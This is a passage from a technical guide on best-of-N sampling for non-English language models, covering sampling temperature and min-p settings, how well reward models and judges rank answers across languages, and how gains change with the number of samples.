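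The best possible mix of temperatures beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some pool sizes. Tuning a single temperature to the pool size removed most of that advantage. An even spread of temperatures did somewhat worse than a tuned single temperature, but never by much. A developer who serves many languages and can't tune the temperature for each one could reasonably use a mix, preferably with fewer samples near T = 1 outside English.

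### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The common method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Gupta and Srikumar used a top-p of 0.95 with a temperature of 0.8, after preliminary experiments in which these settings did not appear to reduce quality. Their main results can't confirm this because the baseline was a random sample with the same settings, so any loss from sampling would affect both the baseline and the selected response.

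Min-p sets a cut-off relative to the most likely token. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines it, a token survives if its probability is at least p times that of the top token. Here are two illustrative steps with p = 0.2:

| Step | Token probabilities | Cut-off | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 80%, 12%, 5%, 3% | 16% | 1 |
| Model is unsure | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 7%, 3% | 6% | 5 |

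Min-p allows variety where several continuations are plausible and removes it where one clearly dominates. In the Japanese example above, it would remove the 0.1% wrong-language token at every step.

Khairi and colleagues used a min-p threshold of 0.2, which is strict. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), the paper that introduced min-p, mainly used 0.05 and 0.1 and describes 0.2 as "not commonly used". The threshold is even stricter if the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before the cut-off, because a token then needs about 32% of the top token's original probability to survive, instead of 20%.

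Khairi and colleagues report a large benefit from min-p when a reward model selects among Aya Expanse's non-English answers. A bar chart in their appendix shows min-p raising the gain over greedy from 5.1 points to 12.4, but their main results table gives 16.27 points for what appears to be the same setting (the same generator, languages, temperature and threshold).

According to its caption, the chart uses development prompts, which would explain the difference, but all the bars except the 12.4 contradict this. The 5.1 matches the average test result without min-p, not the development average of 11.5, and the two bars for another selection method also match test results. The preprint gives an average over both generators of 11.0 points, which fits 16.27 but not 12.4. The higher figure is therefore more likely to be correct, but only the original outputs could confirm it. The benefit of min-p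 is about 7 points if 12.4 is correct and about 11 if 16.27 is.

With Qwen3 8B, adding min-p lowered the gain from reward-model selection, from 7.5 points to 5.9 outside English and from 12.8 to 2.0 in English. For Aya Expanse in English, the gain rose from 5.2 to 19.6. Each single-language figure has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so some of these swings are probably noise. Still, the results don't support min-p as a general improvement.

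Research on single answers also casts doubt on min-p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the human ratings from the original min-p paper. After correction for multiple comparisons, min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 tests. They also ran nine models on English mathematics problems at 31 temperatures and found that min-p was no better than other samplers when all were tuned equally. In a later human study, min-p did better mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than at lower ones. These studies did not test best-of-N, where removing a few terrible candidates could matter more, but a large benefit from min-p at T = 0.7 would be surprising.

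### A starting configuration

For five candidates in a language other than English, the evidence supports this starting point:

- One greedy answer and four samples at a temperature of 0.7.
- No min-p at first, then a comparison with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 on the generator that the system will use.
- A language check on every candidate before the reward model scores it.

Tuning the temperature between 0.7 and 0.9 is unlikely to be worth the effort. Across their tasks and models, Khairi and colleagues found an average HOPE of 48% at 0.7, 47% at 0.8 and 45% at 0.9. Developers who compare temperatures should judge the answers the system returns, not the highest reward in the pool. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) points out that providers do not all expose comparable controls, so developers have less choice with some hosted models.

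### Signs of a bad pool

Near-duplicate candidates lower the expected maximum score. If five candidates amount to three distinct answers, the expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.16. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models often repeat the same core ideas in different words, even on open-ended prompts. Automatic similarity scores can exaggerate this repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that the earlier paper's similarity threshold of 0.8 also flags 20% to 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas, so a developer should read some flagged pairs before changing anything.

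Raising the temperature may not make the candidates much more varied. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) found that, on a story-writing task, higher temperatures did little or nothing to widen the range of human-like text the model covered, and eventually narrowed it. Changing the prompt is worth trying first, since the reply to *Artificial Hivemind* found that doing so reliably increased measured diversity.

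Neither greedy decoding nor min-p reliably prevents answers in the wrong language. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used translation prompts chosen to provoke this error and examined the points where Qwen3 8B was liable to switch languages. The wrong-language token was the most likely one at 56.74% of these points, so greedy decoding would choose it and min-p would keep it. A language check has to allow legitimate mixing, such as "Python" or "iPhone" in a Hindi answer. If every candidate fails the check, the system needs to generate again.

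**The best candidate may be no better than the greedy answer.** Reward scores can't be used to detect this problem in a hedged pool, because the pool includes the greedy answer and its highest reward can never be lower than that answer's. Instead, a speaker of the language can compare the greedy answer with the best of the four samples on a few dozen prompts, without knowing which is which. If the samples rarely win, the first thing to try is a lower temperature. If they often win but the reward model still returns the greedy answer, the problem is in the selection.

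## Choosing a reward model that works in the target language

Best-of-N sampling does not improve the output unless the reward model can rank the candidate answers. Most reward models are trained on English preference data, so a developer with Turkish or Hindi users has to decide whether such a model is good enough or look for one with multilingual training.

### Borrowing a reward model from another language

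In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of several languages and used each one to select answers in the others. They tested this on summarisation in English, German, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese, and on open-ended dialogue in English, Russian and Spanish. A small language model produced 64 candidates per prompt, and evaluators compared the selected candidate with an ordinary answer from the same model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

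Native or advanced speakers judged 100 prompts for each combination of languages. Their win rates, in percent, were:

| Reward model's training language | English summaries | Spanish summaries | English dialogue | Spanish dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.9 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 52.0 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 56.4 |
| German | 61.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 66.3 | – | – |
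| Russian | 51.9 | 63.4 | – | – |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 61.2 | – | – |

Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. Most of the summarisation results still show a gain, but the sample is too small to tell whether a foreign reward model beats a native one. An English-trained reward model choosing among Spanish dialogue answers, the case closest to current practice, scored 52.0%, which could easily be no gain. The Spanish reward model did not do much better there, so the problem may have been the candidate answers.

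A model judge, PaLM-2-L, evaluated many more prompts. On summaries, reward models trained in a language other than the target had an average win rate of 58.8% across the 30 language combinations, compared with 58.7% across the six cases in which the two languages matched. Wu and colleagues also translated the preference data into the target language and trained a new reward model on it. This averaged 57.5%, so the extra work did not improve the win rate.

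### Why a foreign reward model sometimes wins

With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model did better than the native one in all five other languages, by about 5 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation may be the reason. A Turkish reward model may have learned to favour particular Turkish words that happened to appear in good training summaries, a preference that an English-trained reward model would not have. Among 64 Turkish candidates, some will contain many of those words, and the Turkish reward model will pick one of them.

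To test this, they measured how well simple word counts predict each reward model's scores. On average, word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.65) when a reward model scored its own language and 63% (R² = 0.63) when it scored another. This is weak evidence because the difference is tiny and has another possible cause. A reward model that understands a language less well may give noisier scores, which are harder to predict from anything.

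If being foreign were an advantage in itself, the advantage should appear between any two languages. With English excluded, however, native and foreign reward models have similar average win rates: 59.3% and 59.6% as judged by PaLM-2-L, and 59.0% and 58.6% as judged by GPT-4. PaLM-2-L also ranked the English reward model above all five foreign ones on English summaries, which is further evidence against such an advantage. Foreign reward models may still avoid some over-optimisation but lose about as much through poorer comprehension.

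A simpler explanation is that some reward models are better than others whatever language they score. The English reward model had 14,031 training examples for summarisation, while no other language had more than 8,741. But the amount of data can't fully explain the differences in quality, since the Turkish reward model had only 7,855 examples and did about as well as the English one in the GPT-4 evaluation.

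The overall quality of a reward model therefore probably matters more than whether its training language matches the target. However, all six languages in the study are fairly well resourced, so it provides little evidence about a language like Yoruba. *CroCo* provides some indirect evidence for smaller languages. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on the rankings of an English-trained reward model, and the generator's answers improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, according to a model judge. They did not measure how accurate the rankings were in each language.

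### Accuracy across 23 languages

M-RewardBench is the most widely used benchmark for comparing reward models across languages. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built it by using Google Translate to translate about 2,870 English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into 23 languages (counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately). They filtered out prompts with serious translation errors or concepts specific to English. About half of the pairs test reasoning, a quarter test safety, and only a quarter test chat.

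Averaged over all the models in the study, pairwise accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. The differences within a single model can be much larger:

| Model | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B, a reward model | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |

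The earlier conversion from accuracy to correlation implies that BTRM would be less than half as useful for selection in Greek as in Portuguese, a difference that is hidden in an average over languages.

On average, prompted judges scored about 3 points lower in other languages than in English, and dedicated reward models scored more than 8 points lower. The drop could be much larger on the chat pairs, which are the most relevant to open-ended prompts. On those pairs, URM dropped 20.8 points, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4 Turbo.

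Newer models score considerably higher. These averages over the 23 languages come from Zhang and colleagues and from Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*:

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small (2025) | Prompted judge | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | Prompted judge | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | Prompted judge | 86.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | Reward model | 88.2% |
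| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (2026) | Prompted judge | 90.8% |

Skywork-Reward-V2, the English-trained reward model from *CroCo*, beats the best reward model of 2024 by 12 points. It averages 90.7% accuracy in six Western European languages and 87.3% in the other 17. Qwen3.6 scores about 91% in both groups.

mR3 takes the opposite approach, with training data in 72 languages. It is a family of models that write out their reasoning before giving a score or a preference. Anugraha and colleagues started with over three million examples and had a large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, write reasoning for them. They kept examples that it answered correctly in all three of their set-ups: instructions and reasoning both in English, both in the target language, or target-language instructions with English reasoning. They also dropped any that a smaller model could solve consistently, and trained on 100,000 of the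 rest, ordered from easy to hard. They report that mR3 matches or beats GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual reward benchmarks at as little as a ninth of the size. English still worked best as the language for instructions and reasoning, even when the answers were in another language. mR3 has to generate text for every candidate it scores, so it costs more to run than a reward model that outputs one number.

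M-RewardBench does not cover Telugu, Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba, and a high average score is weak evidence of how well a reward model works in a language the benchmark omits. Gureja and colleagues say it is unclear whether a high score leads to better results when the reward model is later used.

### Accurate judges that select badly

Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested this directly for best-of-N in *M-Prometheus*. They sampled 30 answers per prompt from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using m-ArenaHard prompts in French, Chinese and Hindi. Each judge they tested scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the system returned the answer that judge scored highest. They then had an independent judge compare the returned answers with a fixed reference answer, and converted its verdicts into an expected win rate over greedy decoding.

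Some judges were general models guided only by a prompt. Others were further trained for evaluation: Prometheus 2 on English data, Hercule on translated data, and M-Prometheus on data in six languages. All figures are percentages.

| Selecting judge | M-RewardBench accuracy | Win rate, average | French | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 80.8 | 54.6 | 53.3 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
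| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 78.0 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 46.4 | 68.5 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 79.5 | 64.4 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 81.8 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 77.5 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 67.3 | 62.6 | 57.9 | 51.6 | 78.2 |
| Hercule 7B | 65.1 | 64.9 | 61.0 | 56.0 | 77.5 |

Qwen2.5-14B has the highest accuracy and the lowest average win rate. Hercule is almost 16 points less accurate, but its average win rate is about 10 points higher. Across all ten open judges, the correlation between accuracy and win rate is about −0.1, so benchmark accuracy would not have helped a developer choose a judge in this experiment.

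The same thing happened when Pombal and colleagues changed only the training data of a 7B judge. When they added examples that another model had written directly in French, Portuguese and Chinese, the win rate rose from 61.4% to 68.7%, while accuracy on M-RewardBench fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. With translated examples instead, the win rate was 66.5% and accuracy stayed at 78.2%.

Tied scores could explain much of this. The judges gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the system broke ties at random. The sampling temperature was only 0.3, so the 30 candidates were probably similar, and a lenient judge might give most of them the same top score. The system would then be choosing almost at random. Under the normal model, even a judge that never ranks a worse answer above a better one loses most of its value this way:

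| Share of candidates with the top score | Expected gain from 30 candidates, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One candidate, no ties | 2.04 |
| 20% | 1.40 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.35 |

By comparison, a reward model whose scores never tie would gain 0.61, even with a correlation of only 0.3 with quality. A less accurate judge that uses the whole scale can therefore select better responses than a more accurate one that gives nearly every response a 5.

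M-RewardBench does not penalise this in the same way, because a judge can read both answers side by side and pick the better one. Hercule can't compare answers directly, so its accuracy presumably comes from scoring the two answers separately, which is harder but closer to what best-of-N requires.

The tie explanation is inferred from the experiment's design, and counting the tied scores would settle it. Developers can count ties in their own pools in a few minutes. If ties are common and the judge's token probabilities are available, one remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The experiment's result gives more reason for caution about prompted judges than about models like Skywork-Reward-V2, which rarely give tied scores.

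Results also varied widely between languages. Every judge in the table did best in Hindi, probably because Qwen2.5-3B writes uneven Hindi and selection could remove its worst answers. In Chinese, both prompted judges fell below 50%, so using them to choose among 30 samples did no better than greedy decoding. Hercule's Chinese result may be inflated, because no version of Hercule was trained on Chinese and Pombal and colleagues used whichever version scored best.

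### Cultural knowledge

A translated benchmark also can't show whether a reward model recognises a good answer about local customs or idioms. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark built to test this, with 8,576 prompts in ten languages on cultural knowledge, values, safety and language use. The reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

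Model rankings changed considerably between languages. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest English score among the ten leading models, at 77.5%, but scored only 64.3% in Vietnamese. Qwen3-235B, a prompted judge, scored 71.5% in English and 78.4% in Vietnamese, so a developer choosing between them for Vietnamese by their English scores would have picked the weaker of the two.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues then checked whether either benchmark predicts best-of-N results. They used 20 reward models to select from 16 candidates per prompt on three other cultural benchmarks. They ranked the reward models by the quality of the selected answers and compared this ranking with the one from each reward benchmark. The rankings agreed closely for CARB and only weakly for M-RewardBench. When they used 17 reward models for training instead of selection, CARB accuracy explained more than 60% of the variation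 in the results, and M-RewardBench accuracy less than 10%.

This supports the M-Prometheus finding with many more selectors, including conventional reward models. It does not show that CARB is the better guide for general prompts, because the selection tasks were cultural, which favours a cultural benchmark, and one was multiple choice. GPT-4o helped write and check CARB and also rated the open-ended answers, so its preferences may have influenced both the benchmark and the ratings. Some of CARB's advantage may also come from its format, since picking one answer from four is closer to best-of-N than picking one from a pair.

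In one of their diagnostics, which is easy to copy, they made small edits to answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and measured how the score changed. Some edits replaced the key cultural fact with a wrong one, while others only rephrased the answer, changed its language, or removed an explicit mention of the culture. The best reward models' scores changed mainly in response to the wrong fact. Rewording or a change of language had more effect on the weaker models' scores. A native speaker could prepare a few dozen such edits in a day, and a reward model that fails this test is a poor candidate for that language.

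### When the same answer gets a different score

Reward models also score some languages higher than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, using M-RewardBench and its English original. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian and French the lowest. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web text was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to score higher. The translations came from Google Translate, not from professional translators as Zhou and colleagues state, so translation errors may contribute to the differences.

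The effect is large enough to matter when a system applies the same score cut-off to every language. With the cut-off at the median score, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. On safety prompts, one reward model passed 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, although it picked the better answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this problem, because each pair contains answers in only one language.

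A constant shift does not affect best-of-N as long as every candidate is in the same language, because the ranking stays the same.

A reward model's bias toward one language matters when the pool contains more than one, for example because a user mixes Hindi and English and the candidates do too. Suppose the pool has five candidates in each of two languages, equally good on average, but the reward model gives one language a bonus of half a standard deviation. The top-scoring candidate will then be in that language about 70% of the time instead of 50%. The bias in a mixed pool could differ from what Zhou and colleagues measured, since their prompts and answers were in matching languages.

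A rule such as "stop sampling once an answer scores above 2" has a similar problem. If the reward model scores Hindi answers higher than equally good English ones, the system would stop too early in Hindi and keep sampling in English. A separate cut-off for each language could solve this, but it relies on detecting the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi content, a detection tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share of answers that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

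The size of the shift depends on the languages and the model. In *CroCo*, average scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 differed by at most 0.9 points across seven European languages, while scores within each language had a standard deviation of about 6. A developer who serves only those languages could probably ignore the shift. Zhou and colleagues found the highest scores in other languages.

The shift may not be constant within a language either. Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tend to give higher scores to text to which the underlying language model assigns low probability. Within a single language, this tendency depended on the model and the type of prompt. Where it occurs, the reward model would score oddly worded answers above natural ones, changing which candidate is selected.

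### A selection test

Since no benchmark settles the choice, a developer should test a few reward models on the actual task. A reasonable shortlist is an English-trained reward model with a multilingual base, a model with multilingual training, and a prompted judge if the budget allows. For each language:

1. Collect about 200 prompts that speakers of the language wrote themselves, preferably from real use.
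2. Generate one pool of five answers per prompt, with the generator and sampling settings that the system will use, and save it.
3. Have every reward model on the shortlist choose from the same saved pools. Record how often each one gives tied top scores.
4. Add two controls, a random choice and the longest answer.
5. Where the choices differ, show them to native speakers in random order, without saying which model chose which. Allow ties.

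Sharing the pool keeps random sampling differences out of the comparisons. It also saves work, since raters can skip prompts on which two models choose the same answer. The longest-answer control checks whether a reward model is doing little more than measuring length. In Wu and colleagues' dialogue data, the English reward model identified the better Spanish answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a simple length rule.

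Two hundred prompts are enough to detect a useless reward model. Under the normal model, if a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with quality, its choice would differ from the random choice on about 160 prompts and win about 70% of those comparisons. That result would almost never happen by chance.

Ranking two decent reward models is much harder. If their correlations are 0.5 and 0.3 and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 150 prompts, and the better one would win on about 59% of those. A test of this size would confirm the difference only about 60% of the time, and less often if the raters are inconsistent. When the results are close, the cheaper model is a sensible choice.

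Raters could instead rank all five answers to each prompt. This requires more reading, about 1,000 answers per language, but a developer can then use the same rankings to test any number of reward models, including models released later. The rankings also show how much the answers differ in quality, which limits how much any reward model can improve the output.

If native speakers aren't available, a model judge can compare the choices. Ideally, the judge comes from a different model family than the reward model, because a judge with the same biases will miss the reward model's mistakes. If no reward model beats the random choice, the system should use greedy decoding in that language.

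## What experiments measured between 1 and 100 samples

Three papers measured how much answers to open-ended prompts improve when a reward model selects from more samples. Gupta and Srikumar covered the widest range, from 5 to 100 samples. Khairi and colleagues mostly used five samples and went up to 20 in one comparison. *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D’souza and colleagues, 2025) later tested every number of samples from 1 to 15. All three papers found gains, but the gains level off at different numbers of samples.

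### From 5 to 100 samples

Gupta and Srikumar sampled answers from six models, including Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B, in nine languages of the Aya Evaluation Suite and seven of m-ArenaHard. They selected among the answers with two reward models, both trained on English preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared each selected answer with one random sample from the same generator.

Gains appeared at N = 5, the smallest pool tested, and leveled off near N = 25. On the Aya suite at N = 100, a reward model with only 2 billion parameters gave a net win rate above 20 points for every generator, and above 35 points for the Llama models. Reward models also improved answers on m-ArenaHard, where selecting by perplexity (a measure of how well a language model predicts the text) made no measurable difference.

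These gains are too large to be noise. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a net win rate in one language is about 7 points. Even if the errors in all nine languages were perfectly correlated, so that averaging did not reduce them, a gain of 20 points would be almost three standard errors.

These gains are still far below the theoretical limit. If the same reward model were used to both select and judge the responses, the net win rate would reach 98 points at N = 100. In the joint-normal model, a net win rate of 35 points implies a correlation of only 0.25 between reward and quality, equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 58%. A net win rate of 20 points implies a correlation of 0.14.

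Those correlations are probably too low, because the judge's errors also shrink the measured gain. If the judge reversed one verdict in five at random, a true net win rate of 58 points would appear as 35, and the implied correlation would be 0.44. A low measured gain could therefore come from a weak reward model or an unreliable judge, and these results can't show which.

The flattening near N = 25 looks like a limit on what selection can achieve, but the joint-normal model produces much the same shape without one. With a correlation of 0.25, it predicts these net win rates over a random sample:

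| N | Predicted net win rate | Gain per extra sample since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 points | – |
| 25 | 27 points | 0.55 points |
| 100 | 35 points | 0.10 points |

After N = 25, the slope is less than a fifth of its earlier value, so the curve would look almost flat on an ordinary chart. It would still rise another 7 points by N = 100.

Human ratings collected by Wu and colleagues provide a rough check on the size of the gains. With ties ignored, an English-trained reward model gave a net win rate of about 35 points on Spanish summaries but only 4 on Spanish dialogue. A gain of 35 points is therefore plausible but depends heavily on the task.

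### Five samples against the greedy answer

Khairi and colleagues measured gains over the greedy answer. They used a much larger reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, to select from hedged pools of five (the greedy answer and four samples).

On the development prompts, averaged over Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen3 8B, best-of-N gained 6.4 points in English and 7.0 points in the other six languages. Outside English, Aya Expanse gained 11.5 points and Qwen3 only 2.5. On the test prompts, with the same sampling method, Qwen3 gained more outside English than Aya Expanse did, 7.5 points compared with 5.1.

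The results by language, in points over greedy, were:

| Language | Aya, development | Aya, test | Qwen3, development | Qwen3, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Chinese | 5.2 | 7.6 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| French | 14.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| German | 17.2 | 0.8 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Japanese | 16.4 | −0.4 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Russian | 11.6 | 8.8 | −1.6 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 16.0 |

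On the test prompts, Aya Expanse had its smallest gains in German and Japanese, the two languages that appear to benefit most in the first column.

Most of this variation could be noise. The published standard error for each language's test results is between 5.5 and 5.8 points. Within each column, the standard deviation across languages is between 3.7 and 5.4 points, which is no more than sampling error alone would produce. A difference between two languages would have to be about 16 points to be convincing. Qwen3's results are somewhat more consistent, with Spanish highest and German lowest both times, but one repeated ordering of seven languages is weak evidence.

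The standard errors are also too large for the test set that Khairi and colleagues describe. With 498 prompts per language, the standard error of a net win rate cannot exceed 4.5 points. Each test result probably comes from about 250 prompts, because every single-language score is a multiple of 0.4 points, as 250 prompts would give, and a score such as 5.2 is impossible with 498.

Averages over several languages are more reliable. If the errors in different languages are independent, the six-language average for one generator has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the reversal between the two generators is larger than chance would usually produce. But the two generators were tested on different prompts, and errors may be shared between languages because the prompts are translations of one another. Either could explain the reversal, so it is unclear from these data which generator benefits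 more.

Adding min-p, the sampling cut-off discussed earlier, changed the picture again:

| Prompts and sampling | Aya, English | Aya, other languages | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, without min-p | 12.0 | 11.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Test, without min-p | 5.2 | 5.1 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| Test, with min-p | 19.6 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

The bottom row contains the paper's headline results. The 16.3-point gain for Aya Expanse is the most favourable of three measurements, so a new deployment may gain less.

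Across all three rows and both generators, the average gain is 8.7 points in English and 8.1 in the other languages. For these well-resourced languages, there is no sign that selection with a reward model works worse outside English.

Official language support in the reward model's base model, Llama 3.1, didn't make a visible difference either. Llama 3.1 officially supports French, German and Spanish but not Chinese, Japanese or Russian. Averaged over the four columns of the table by language, the gain is 6.8 points in the three supported languages and 6.6 in the other three. Llama 3.1 has presumably still seen a lot of text in all six, so these results are weak evidence about languages that are rare in its training data.

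Khairi and colleagues also tested Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters. Selecting from five of its answers improved on its greedy answer by 7.5 points in languages other than English and by 1.6 points in English, a gain well within the noise.

In languages other than English, the two small generators each gained 6 to 7 points of plain win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

GPT-4o judged the selected answers, and it had also rated how much better the preferred answer was in the preference pairs used to train the reward model. The reward model may therefore have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences, which would inflate all these results. Native speakers would then see a smaller improvement.

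### Curves from 1 to 20 samples

To see when to stop adding samples, Khairi and colleagues plotted Aya Expanse's gain over greedy decoding for pools of 1 to 20 answers, averaged over the non-English languages. They compared best-of-N with a method in which a general language model reads all the candidates at once and picks one. That method did better with 5 to 15 samples, while best-of-N did better in larger pools.

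The vertical axis of this plot runs from about 4 to 16 points, so best-of-N stayed clearly ahead of greedy decoding on average. But the gain should be about zero at N = 1, which is below the axis's range, so the line is unreliable for the first few samples.

Separate curves for English, French, Japanese and Russian were much less smooth, and at some pool sizes the selected answers lost to the greedy ones. Best-of-N improved more reliably with extra samples than the other two selection methods compared. Khairi and colleagues attribute the unevenness to a mismatch between the selection methods and the judge, since the reward itself rose smoothly up to 40 samples.

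Noise could also explain much of it. Under the joint-normal model, going from 5 to 10 samples should add roughly 4 to 9 points to Aya Expanse's development average, depending on how good the greedy answer is. The standard error in a single language is nearly 6 points at each pool size, so the measured curve can easily dip where the true gain is rising.

*Making, not Taking* has the most detailed curve for small pools, covering every size from 1 to 15 samples in English, German, Chinese and French on m-ArenaHard v2.0 prompts. An in-house multilingual reward model, which scores 87.6% on M-RewardBench, selected the answers. GPT-4o judged them against answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger opponent than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

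Best-of-N needed roughly four samples to raise the win rate by about 6 points, and the gains levelled off beyond seven.

The paper does not name the generator for this curve, but it was probably Command A. The plotted win rates range from about 30% to 55%, while Aya Expanse 8B's greedy answers won only about a quarter of comparisons against the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. The curve may describe a strong generator, and a small one could behave differently.

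The plateau after seven samples is also hard to distinguish from slow growth. If four samples gain 6 points, the joint-normal model predicts gains of about 8 points at N = 7 and 10 at N = 15. With 498 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.2 points for a single language and at least 1.1 for an average over four languages, so a real rise of 2 points between N = 7 and N = 15 could easily look flat.

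### Why the curves flatten at different points

The main differences between the experiments are:

| | Gupta and Srikumar | Khairi and colleagues, first paper | *Making, not Taking* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | Six, including Llama models and Qwen2.5-72B | Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen3 8B, Command A | Probably Command A |
| Languages | Nine on the Aya suite, seven on m-ArenaHard | Seven | Four |
| Pool sizes | 5 to 100 | 5 for the main results, 1 to 20 in one plot | 1 to 15 |
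| Temperature | 0.8, with top-p | 0.7, with the greedy answer in the pool | 0.7 |
| Reward model | Two, trained on English preferences | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | In-house, multilingual |
| Opponent | A random sample from the same generator | Greedy answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Typical gain | Net win rate above 20 points at N = 100 | Net win rate of 7.0 points over greedy at N = 5, outside English | Win rate up about 6 points at N = 4 |
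| Flattening | Near 25 | Unclear | After 7 |

The range of pool sizes may explain most of the disagreement about flattening. The expected maximum of N normal draws never stops rising, so it has no natural plateau. Where it seems to level off depends on where the chart ends:

| Largest pool on the chart | Pool size at the apparent bend | Share of the final gain reached there |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 78% |
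| 100 | 25 | 78% |

These pool sizes match those in the experiments. The same theoretical curve would appear to flatten after 7 samples in one paper and near 25 in the other, even if both used identical models, languages and judges. The finding that gains flatten after seven samples therefore partly reflects the experiment's limit of 15 samples.

Gupta and Srikumar's smallest pool was 5 samples, where the joint-normal model already predicts 46% of the quality gain at N = 100. Their curve therefore cannot show whether two or three samples would have been enough for most of that early gain. The range from 1 to 5 samples is the most important part of the curve for a developer with a small budget, and only *Making, not Taking* covers it well.

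Plotting the gain against the logarithm of N would make real plateaus easier to spot. On that scale the theoretical curve is nearly straight, so a sharp bend would point to a ceiling on quality or to errors in the reward model.

Measured gains are lower at every N when the baseline is the greedy answer instead of a random sample. In the joint-normal model, the correlation of 0.25 that fits the Llama results gives a net win rate of 16 points over a random sample at N = 5. Against a greedy answer 0.2 standard deviations above the average sample, the same correlation gives about 7 points, which matches what Khairi and colleagues measured on their development prompts in languages other than English. Gains above 20 points in one paper and 7 points in another may therefore reflect similar selection quality.

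When the opponent is Gemini 2.5 Pro, it probably beats every candidate on many prompts, which limits the total gain and could make the curve level off sooner. This problem is rare when the opponent is a random sample from the same generator.

Gupta and Srikumar sampled at a slightly higher temperature, 0.8 rather than 0.7. At a lower temperature, later samples are more likely to repeat earlier ones, so the number of distinct samples grows more slowly than N. But such a small difference in temperature is unlikely to move the bend from 7 to 25 on its own.

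**Reward model and judge.** Random errors by the judge reduce the measured gain by about the same proportion at every pool size, so they don't change the shape of the curve. Systematic errors by the reward model, such as high rewards for answers the judge dislikes, can make the curve flatten early or decline. The three papers used different reward models and two different judges, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect.

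Correct solutions to the harder programming and mathematics problems in m-ArenaHard may be rare, in which case more samples keep helping for longer. For an easy question from the Aya suite, the first few answers may already include one so good that the judge couldn't recognise a better one.

A single experiment, which none of the three papers ran in full, could separate these causes with a moderate amount of compute. It would draw 100 answers per prompt once, save them, and select from random subsets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 100. Several reward models and judges could then score the same pools, with the greedy answer and a random sample as baselines.

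### Languages covered, and work since 2025

The evidence is strongest for a small group of widely used languages. Khairi and colleagues note that all seven languages in their first paper are high-resource. Their *Making, not Taking* (ICLR 2026) adds Arabic, Italian, Korean and Portuguese to its tests with five samples, but the curve from 1 to 15 samples covers only four languages.

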